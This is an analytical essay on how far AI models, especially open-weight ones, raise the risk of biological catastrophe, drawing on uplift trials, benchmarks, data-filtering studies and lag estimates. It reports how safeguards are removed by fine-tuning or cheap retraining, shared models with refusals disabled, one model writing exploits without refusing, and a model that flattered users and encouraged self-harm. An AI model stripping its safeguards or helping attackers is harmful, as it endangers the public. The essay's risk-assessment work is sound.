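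But the average can be very high even when the median is zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that deaths from attacks follow a power law, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer. In the long run, the deadlier attacks would then cause about three times as many deaths in total, and most of the expected deaths would come from attacks so rare that none has happened yet. Terrorism in general shows some of this pattern, as the September 11 attacks caused the vast majority of American terrorism deaths.

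Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the pattern to the largest death tolls and calculate that 14 attacks in a million would kill more than five billion people. They call this extrapolation naive, and I agree. Their formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, though most have killed nobody. It also uses data on chemical and biological attacks with limited casualties to predict death tolls that probably only a contagious disease could cause. I wouldn't rely on the 14 in a million figure at all, but they are right to warn against judging the danger by the typical attack.

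### Why have biological attackers failed?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons for the express purpose of causing human extinction. It had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library, and between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that these attempts caused no disease, and conclude that the cult had not taken even the first substantive step towards an effective biological weapon.

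NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a later investigation in which a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Danzig attributed the difference between Aum's biological and chemical programmes to the kind of skill each required. He is quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. The chemist behind the Tokyo sarin attack had only a master's degree. In Tin and colleagues' data, chemical events killed an average of 2.2 people and biological events 0.15.

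Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Jefferson and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Weak tacit knowledge** could go into a manual, but nobody has put it there, perhaps because it would be impractical or because they don't want to.
- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is in the hands. Amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of one exercise was using a pipette, and experienced members said it had taken them weeks to learn.
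- **Collective tacit knowledge** comes from experts in different fields working together, and no one member of the team has all of it.

Published papers can omit how much craft skill an experiment needs. Kathleen Vogel, a researcher on biological weapons, interviewed the scientists who built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that one of the most difficult steps depended on craft skills, and the published protocols gave no indication of this. Governments have had the same trouble. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that state weapons programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much governments invested. Scaling up from a laboratory sample to large-scale production could take several years, even with the right experts.

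These findings are a serious objection to Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, at least if "knowledge" means something a person can download. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the objection to new tools, including AI, in a podcast published by George Mason University (2024). She argued that they don't remove the barrier, because using them and fixing the problems they create takes expertise of its own.

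The best reply is that technology sometimes removes the need for skill. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things easier to engineer, as a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues point out that outsiders will find biology easier to misuse if it becomes as routine as its promoters promise, but not if it still depends on craft, in which case the promoters have oversold it.

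AI probably helps with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. A lone attacker can use a model to learn the tricks that manuals leave out and to get some of the help that colleagues would otherwise provide. A novice might also use it to find out why an experiment failed, but would still need practice to do the experiment properly.

How much this matters depends on how many difficult steps there are, because an attacker has to succeed at all of them. Suppose there are five, and a novice has one chance in ten at each:

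$$s = 0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

With a thousand attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1%. A tutor that doubled the novice's chance at every step would multiply s by 32 and raise the yearly risk to 27%. If a tutor made four steps certain but the fifth remained impossible, s would be zero. So a model could pass many tests of biological knowledge and still be no use to an attacker, if the tests left out the step where attackers fail.

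Commercial drones are an example of a tool that needs little tacit knowledge, because they arrive assembled and the hard engineering is already done. In January 2017 the Islamic State began using them to scout and find targets among the forces fighting it. Tin and colleagues say the group also became interested in using drones for chemical or biological attacks, but they don't report that it carried any out. Cheap drones made aerial surveillance widely available without making mass killing easy.

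### Do the able and the willing overlap?

Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001, had the training that Aum's biologists lacked. The letters killed five people, and estimates of the number infected range from 17 in Millett and Snyder-Beattie to at least 22 in Jefferson and colleagues. A rule that reserved dangerous biology for qualified people would not have stopped him, because he was qualified.

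But even the expert killed only five people. Jefferson and colleagues argue that terrorists who use biology have mostly wanted to cause panic and disruption, not as many deaths as possible. Their clearest example is the Rajneeshee cult, which contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984 to keep voters away from an Oregon election and win seats in local government. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, call this one of the largest bioterrorism incidents in American history.

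Jefferson and colleagues put Aum in the same category, which is hard to reconcile with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's account of a cult seeking human extinction. Aum's low casualties don't show which account is right, since a group whose weapon doesn't work will cause few casualties whatever it wants. Others have also wanted mass death, such as R.I.S.E., a group that tried to contaminate Chicago's water in 1972 and hoped to protect nature by killing most of humanity. Only people like these should count toward p. More people want to frighten a government or swing an election, but most of them would presumably have no use for a plague.

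If highly capable people are less likely to want mass death, as Amodei suggests, a small group of experts poses less risk than the table implies. If they were ten times less likely to attack than the general public, the risk from 100,000 of them would fall from 4.9% to 0.5% a year. The factor of ten is a guess, because the historical record contains too few cases to measure the difference.

### What if attempts affect one another?

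The model treats attempts as independent, but attackers may share a method, and if the method is bad they will all fail. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a method doesn't work, and a 1% chance that it works for one attacker in a hundred. The average success rate is still one in 10,000. With a thousand attempts, however, the chance of any catastrophe that year is about 1%, rather than the 9.5% it would be if the attempts were independent. But if one catastrophe happens, about nine others will probably happen too.

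AI could increase this kind of dependence, since attackers who consult the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Imitation also makes attacks dependent on one another. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy weapon, the idea of another would occur to people everywhere.

Alexander's case for leaving open-weight models alone for now depends on early attacks making later ones less likely by prompting governments to act. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attacks will be small. In his example, somebody kills two people with anthrax, and the government panics and bans everything long before anyone can wipe out a town.

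The anthrax letters of 2001 support the claim about panic. They killed five people, and by one estimate that Jefferson and colleagues cite, the United States spent more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence in the years after 2001.

Alexander gives the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is still at the twice-as-effective stage. If that stage lasts a year and incidents average one a year, the chance of no warning is 37%. A deadly warning is even less likely, because at most 19 biological events in the 31 years Tin and colleagues studied killed anybody. At that rate, the chance of a year without a fatal event is at least 54%.

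Alexander replies that attacks will become more frequent as they become easier, and that AI hacking will alarm governments first anyway. Both claims are plausible, but a government that waits for a warning must be able to act on it, and banning an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Why would halving the attackers do so little?

Halving p in the model nearly halves the annual risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%, a far bigger cut than the 5% or 10% that Bostrom expects from halving the apocalyptic residual. The results differ because the model assumes the danger of the weapon is known, whereas Bostrom is uncertain how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe.

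His figures depend on how wide that uncertainty is. If the number required could lie anywhere from one attacker up to the whole residual, a range of m equally likely powers of ten, halving the residual cuts the risk by

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{m}\approx\frac{0.30}{m}$$

This comes to 10% when m is 3 and 5% when m is 6.

The simple model gives a similar answer if we treat its inputs as uncertain too. If the expected number of successful attacks a year could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with each power of ten equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe in a year is about 54%. Halving the number of attackers reduces it only to 49%, because in many of these cases the risk is already negligible or disaster is almost certain either way.

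Bostrom's result therefore follows from ignorance about the weapon, and better evidence could overturn it. If we learned that some capability carried a risk of a few percent a year, persuading half of the would-be attackers to give up would cut that risk almost in half.

### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs and computers, though many people in technology said they could. He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one. By one index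 of lethality per dollar, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equal.

Later data give little support to Hanson's opponents. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* identifies 353 incidents, with a peak of 32 in 2016 and a fall to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. It also records only 44 deaths, while Tin and colleagues count 965 from chemical agents over a shorter period. Because the two death counts differ by a factor of about twenty, we should be cautious about reading a trend into either database.

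Hanson is right that the evidence doesn't show the trend people talk about. But if most of the danger comes from rare extremes, we'd expect the series to stay flat until the first extreme occurs. Lethality per dollar can also mislead, because an attacker doesn't always pay the full price. A thief doesn't pay to develop the warhead he steals, and someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it.

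Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a deeper reason why the missing trend doesn't settle the matter. The hypothesis concerns every technology people might ever invent, so no record of past harm can test it. Nielsen, a scientist who held the opposite view for most of his life, thinks the important question is whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing immense destruction. The rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely even without much stronger policing.

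Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to light a hot enough fire, it could spread across the sands and consume everything in its path. Until then, the idea would have sounded absurd to them. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this scenario.

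He uses similar reasoning to argue that disaster could be easy to cause even though it hasn't happened by chance, so its absence is no reason for complacency. Chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands how matter behaves can go straight to the dangerous ones.

The trouble with Nielsen's defence is that it lets almost no reassuring evidence count against the hypothesis. A thousand more years without catastrophe wouldn't refute a claim about technologies that nobody has invented yet. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, but thinks that experience can still make it more or less plausible, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make us worry. That seems a fair reason to study the possibility, but it is a much weaker reason to build Bostrom's surveillance system, and Nielsen would be extremely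 hesitant to accept such a system. Hanson worries that rules designed around unlikely extremes tend to be bad, and that stronger government has extreme dangers of its own.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gave up too early on milder measures. He offers two, which he describes more as additions to Bostrom's proposals than as criticisms of them. One is for researchers to map which technologies lead to which others. They could then identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them instead of leaving invention to chance. Ćirković doesn't think the complexity of the task makes it hopeless, and notes that a good mechanic doesn't despair because a car has thousands of parts. But the map would also be useful to people looking for a dangerous technology. Nielsen notes that early warnings about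 AI seem to have inspired several people to found the leading AI companies.

Ćirković also proposes that who belongs to the apocalyptic residual can change, because experience turns people into would-be destroyers. He suspects that totalitarian rule is one of the main causes. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, mass surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

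Ćirković's main example comes from fiction, as Joy's vengeful biologist did, and he gives no estimate of how many people surveillance would radicalize. Bostrom argues that halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly. If the reduction is only 5% or 10%, then doubling the residual would add only a similar amount, and a surveillance system that stopped most attacks could easily make up for that. Ćirković's objection is much stronger against surveillance that is oppressive and not very effective.

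## What do downloadable models change that hosted ones do not?

Suppose a company discovers, a month after launching a model, that the model triples an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus. If the company hosts the model, it can block the relevant questions the same day, search its logs for the people who asked them, close their accounts, or take the model offline. If it has published the weights, it can do very little except warn people.

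### What does the developer give up?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the hosted models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

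The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use and notice an account that returns for weeks to the same dangerous project. The developer of an open-weight model sees nothing by default. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe a partial exception. Some people run open-weight models on commercial platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which know which models their customers use, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with those platforms. This should help most with very large models, which few people can run at home. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run a smaller model privately.

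Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model after a ban and run it without the developer's classifiers. They can also remove safeguards that the developer added through training.

Some open-weight models have patchy safeguards even before anyone modifies them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers only typed requests and did not alter the weights.

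When somebody finds a new way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it and pass it on. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights admits that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

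Permanence is also one reason people want open weights. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. No company can change or retire their copies. Nobody has found a way to guarantee this to hospitals and scientists without also guaranteeing it to terrorists.

### How much does a release add?

Irreversibility makes a bad release worse, but it doesn't show that any particular release is bad. For that we need the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues proposed working it out in six steps, and tried the steps on the use of AI to find flaws in software:

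1. **Name the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or governments use a model to search for software flaws automatically.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for this, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools on their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough.
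4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model. They also doubted that hosting would help much, because searching for flaws is normal security work and a developer would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.
5. **Ask how easily defence can respond.** Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and defenders have better access to the systems they protect.
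6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" set out steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It found that this risk was low for cybersecurity but not for fake sexual images of real people, where open-weight models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to imagine. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete, which helps explain why people who had read the same studies disagreed so much.

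The answer on software flaws has since become more worrying. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Researchers did this, not criminals, but it is the kind of evidence that step 4 lacked in 2024. A government or company can redo the analysis when new evidence appears, but it can't take back weights that somebody has already released based on the earlier answer.

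Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits, and it can't assess a threat that nobody has thought of.

The most important objection concerns what happens over many releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only a little risk to the one before until the total is unacceptable. Suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and that one new model a month raises it by a tenth of its current level. After two years the risk is

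$$0.1\%\times 1.1^{24}\approx 1\%$$

The risk has grown almost tenfold, though each release added less than a tenth of a percentage point. Every developer could truthfully say that its model made hardly any difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning. The obvious remedy is to compare the total risk with a fixed limit, in addition to comparing each model with the last one, but somebody would have to choose the limit and measure the total.

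Comparisons with hosted models have a similar weakness. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, and only light checks for those well below them. This is sensible if the best closed models are harmless. If they are dangerous, a much less capable open-weight model may be dangerous too, and its developer can't monitor its use the way a closed model's provider can.

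### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can try to estimate how much harm a model could do before releasing it. Testing the original model isn't enough, because attackers can change it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained private versions of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology or hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

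They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its label for models that could, among other things, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

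Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered. OpenAI published the weights after its safety advisers agreed that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a much better test than counting how often the released model refuses. It may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added in biology, because the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training. But they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, to represent what an attacker would have after getting past o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped some attackers, gpt-oss gave those attackers more than the comparison suggests.

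The comparison also went out of date quickly. By late January 2026, less than six months after the release of gpt-oss, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had matched o3 on Epoch AI's general index. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so a more dangerous level of capability was close. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also still train it with methods invented later.

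### Can developers leave out the dangerous knowledge?

Because safeguards added late in training are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered for hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

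The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but no better than chance on one set of questions about hazardous biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information from a document somebody gave it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for such documents may not need the model. That is true of an expert, but a novice might need the model to explain them.

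OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This barely contradicts the more successful result, since half the text may still be enough to learn the subject.

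Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of knowledge. That suits some areas of biology better than hacking, because removing all information about software flaws would stop a model from helping a hospital fix its computers as well as from attacking them.

The 2026 tests gave discouraging results on how long filtering lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone with suitable data could undo the protection described in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Because the model is so small, ten thousand training steps take only about ten hours on one rented chip.

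Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments concern specialized biological models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. The team trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins, to find out what such exclusions achieve.

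The exclusions weakened the models roughly where intended. As model size increased, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and the filter made almost no difference to predictions for some others. Further training restored nearly all of the lost ability. This training cost more for larger models, but even the largest, with three billion parameters, took only $47 to $79.

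Cost therefore won't stop anyone. A lack of expertise or data might, since Maiwald and colleagues point out that some people can't retrain a model and that suitable data may be hard to get. But only one person has to succeed, because a restored biology model could then be shared. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled. Attackers who could never have removed the protection themselves could then use the restored model.

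Researchers are looking for safeguards that are harder to undo. *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can use the excluded material during training to make a model harder to retrain on it later. It also notes that earlier methods proved much less durable under stronger tests than researchers had reported. Another approach concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer removes before release. The developer could then offer the complete version only to people it trusts.

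### How long until a hosted capability becomes downloadable?

If no safeguard lasts, hosting can protect the public only until open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers generally estimate this lead time by taking an open-weight model and finding when closed models reached the same level. They differ in what they test and in what they count as the same level.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model to match its score. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

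Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day from January to late May 2026. It gets its figure of four months by counting an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Much of the disagreement between published estimates may come from choices like this one.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models do, and the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

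$$5.5\times\log_2 1.74\approx 4.4\text{ months}$$

| What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
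| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Developers' own claims can make the lag look shorter. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI created and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If open-weight and closed models both continued on their current trends, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months for the period between 2023 and late 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI warned that the shorter lag it found on hacking does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of April 2026. On CAISI's test of building exploits, the open-weight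 GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, one of the models behind those jumps, scored 57%.

None of these estimates measures the lag in biology separately, though that lag would matter most for a plague. The closest evidence is OpenAI's worst-case study, in which the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss.

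## How much do AI models help a novice cause biological harm?

Researchers can't directly measure how much a model helps a novice cause biological harm, because the experiment would require people to make a biological weapon, so they use substitutes. The cheapest is to give a model an exam on laboratory work and compare its score with that of human experts. The exam tests what the model knows, but not whether a beginner would think to ask it the right question or notice a wrong answer.

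In a planning exercise, people write plans for an attack or some other difficult project, and specialists grade them. Ideally, some of the planners can use a model and others have only the internet. The exercise tests how well people plan with a model's help, but a plan that impresses a grader might still fail in a laboratory.

In a laboratory trial, people do real experiments with harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. This is the best test of practical skill, but it takes months, and newer models have usually appeared by the time the results come out. It also tends to leave out the steps an attacker would need before and after the laboratory work, such as getting the materials.

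### "The information is already online"

When Anthropic began warning about chatbots and biological weapons in 2023, sceptics replied that attackers could get the same information from Google. Two planning exercises published in early 2024 seemed to support this view.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 36 people with varying levels of expertise to plan biological attacks. Those who used one AI model scored slightly lower than those with only the internet, and those who used another model scored slightly higher. Both differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The models also refused many requests, which hindered their users.

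OpenAI ran a larger study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. These differences, too, could have been due to chance.

Both studies are out of date, because they tested models from 2023, and they had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate effect. But they are the main reason *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the early evidence of uplift beyond internet access as limited. Amodei says the sceptics were wrong even then, because search engines never supplied the practical know-how. He also says that by the end of 2023 models clearly went beyond Google on some steps, but he doesn't say which measurements showed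 this.

The Virology Capabilities Test provided better evidence in 2025. It has 279 questions about methods and troubleshooting in virology laboratories. To answer one correctly, a model or person must pick all the true statements from a list. With four statements, a random guess would be right one time in sixteen. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI, averaged 22%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was scoring 58%.

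That result is remarkable but easy to overinterpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out an entire misuse. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many questions on tests of this kind no longer reveal anything about what new models can do. The recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

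An exam given to a model also doesn't measure how well a person can use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using models with novices using only the internet. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had taken.

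This is the strongest published evidence against the claim that models add nothing beyond what a search engine provides, because the comparison group could use a search engine. But it has weaknesses, including that only ten people, none with a science background, took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Everyone knew which group they were in, and a few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. Even so, an effect this large would be hard to explain by these flaws alone.

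Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

### "But models can't help from beginning to end"

Amodei writes that sceptics then retreated to the objection that models could teach theory but not help anyone obtain a weapon. He answers with Anthropic's mid-2025 estimate that its models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

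The success was largely on paper. In Anthropic's early 2025 trial, novices with a model wrote somewhat better attack plans than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such trials have also been small. Zhang and colleagues mention samples of eight to ten people, and the true effect could easily be much larger or smaller than a doubling measured on so few people.

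The results still led Anthropic to add stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution, as it had not shown that the model would help them.

The best evidence about practical work comes from a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. Then 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,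 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

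Only four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) and five of the other 76 participants (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

This trial doesn't prove that AI fails to help novices in the laboratory, though people have cited it as proof. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

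The results look slightly different task by task. For growing cells, the success rate was 69% with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference met that standard. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group.

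Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The result is compatible with the doubling that Amodei describes but hard to reconcile with a tripling.

Even a 1.4-fold gain, if it applied to each of five independent steps, would make completing all five 5.4 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. AI users got further through the process, but no more of them completed it.

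Even a large uplift in such a trial would not raise the danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase seems reasonable because Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and let them do the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. But this subject is hard to forecast. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the original trial, far above the actual results.

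### Why did the novices fail?

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text cannot supply. Some of the participants' responses support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident that the models were helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

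Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suspected that the models were more to blame. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

Only 29 AI users made choices that could have worked in this task, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded in the hands-on part. The original analysis counted 56 users who had requested the right materials. Using that number would lower the success rate to 21% and suggest that poor hands-on skill was the main problem, but many of the 56 had also requested several wrong materials and then used those.

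So just over half of the 60 people who requested materials failed at least partly because they lacked good advice about a problem they had to solve on a computer. The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skill, because those who chose correctly were probably also more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. But they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. If the models' errors were a large part of the obstacle in 2025, repeating the trial today could show more uplift.

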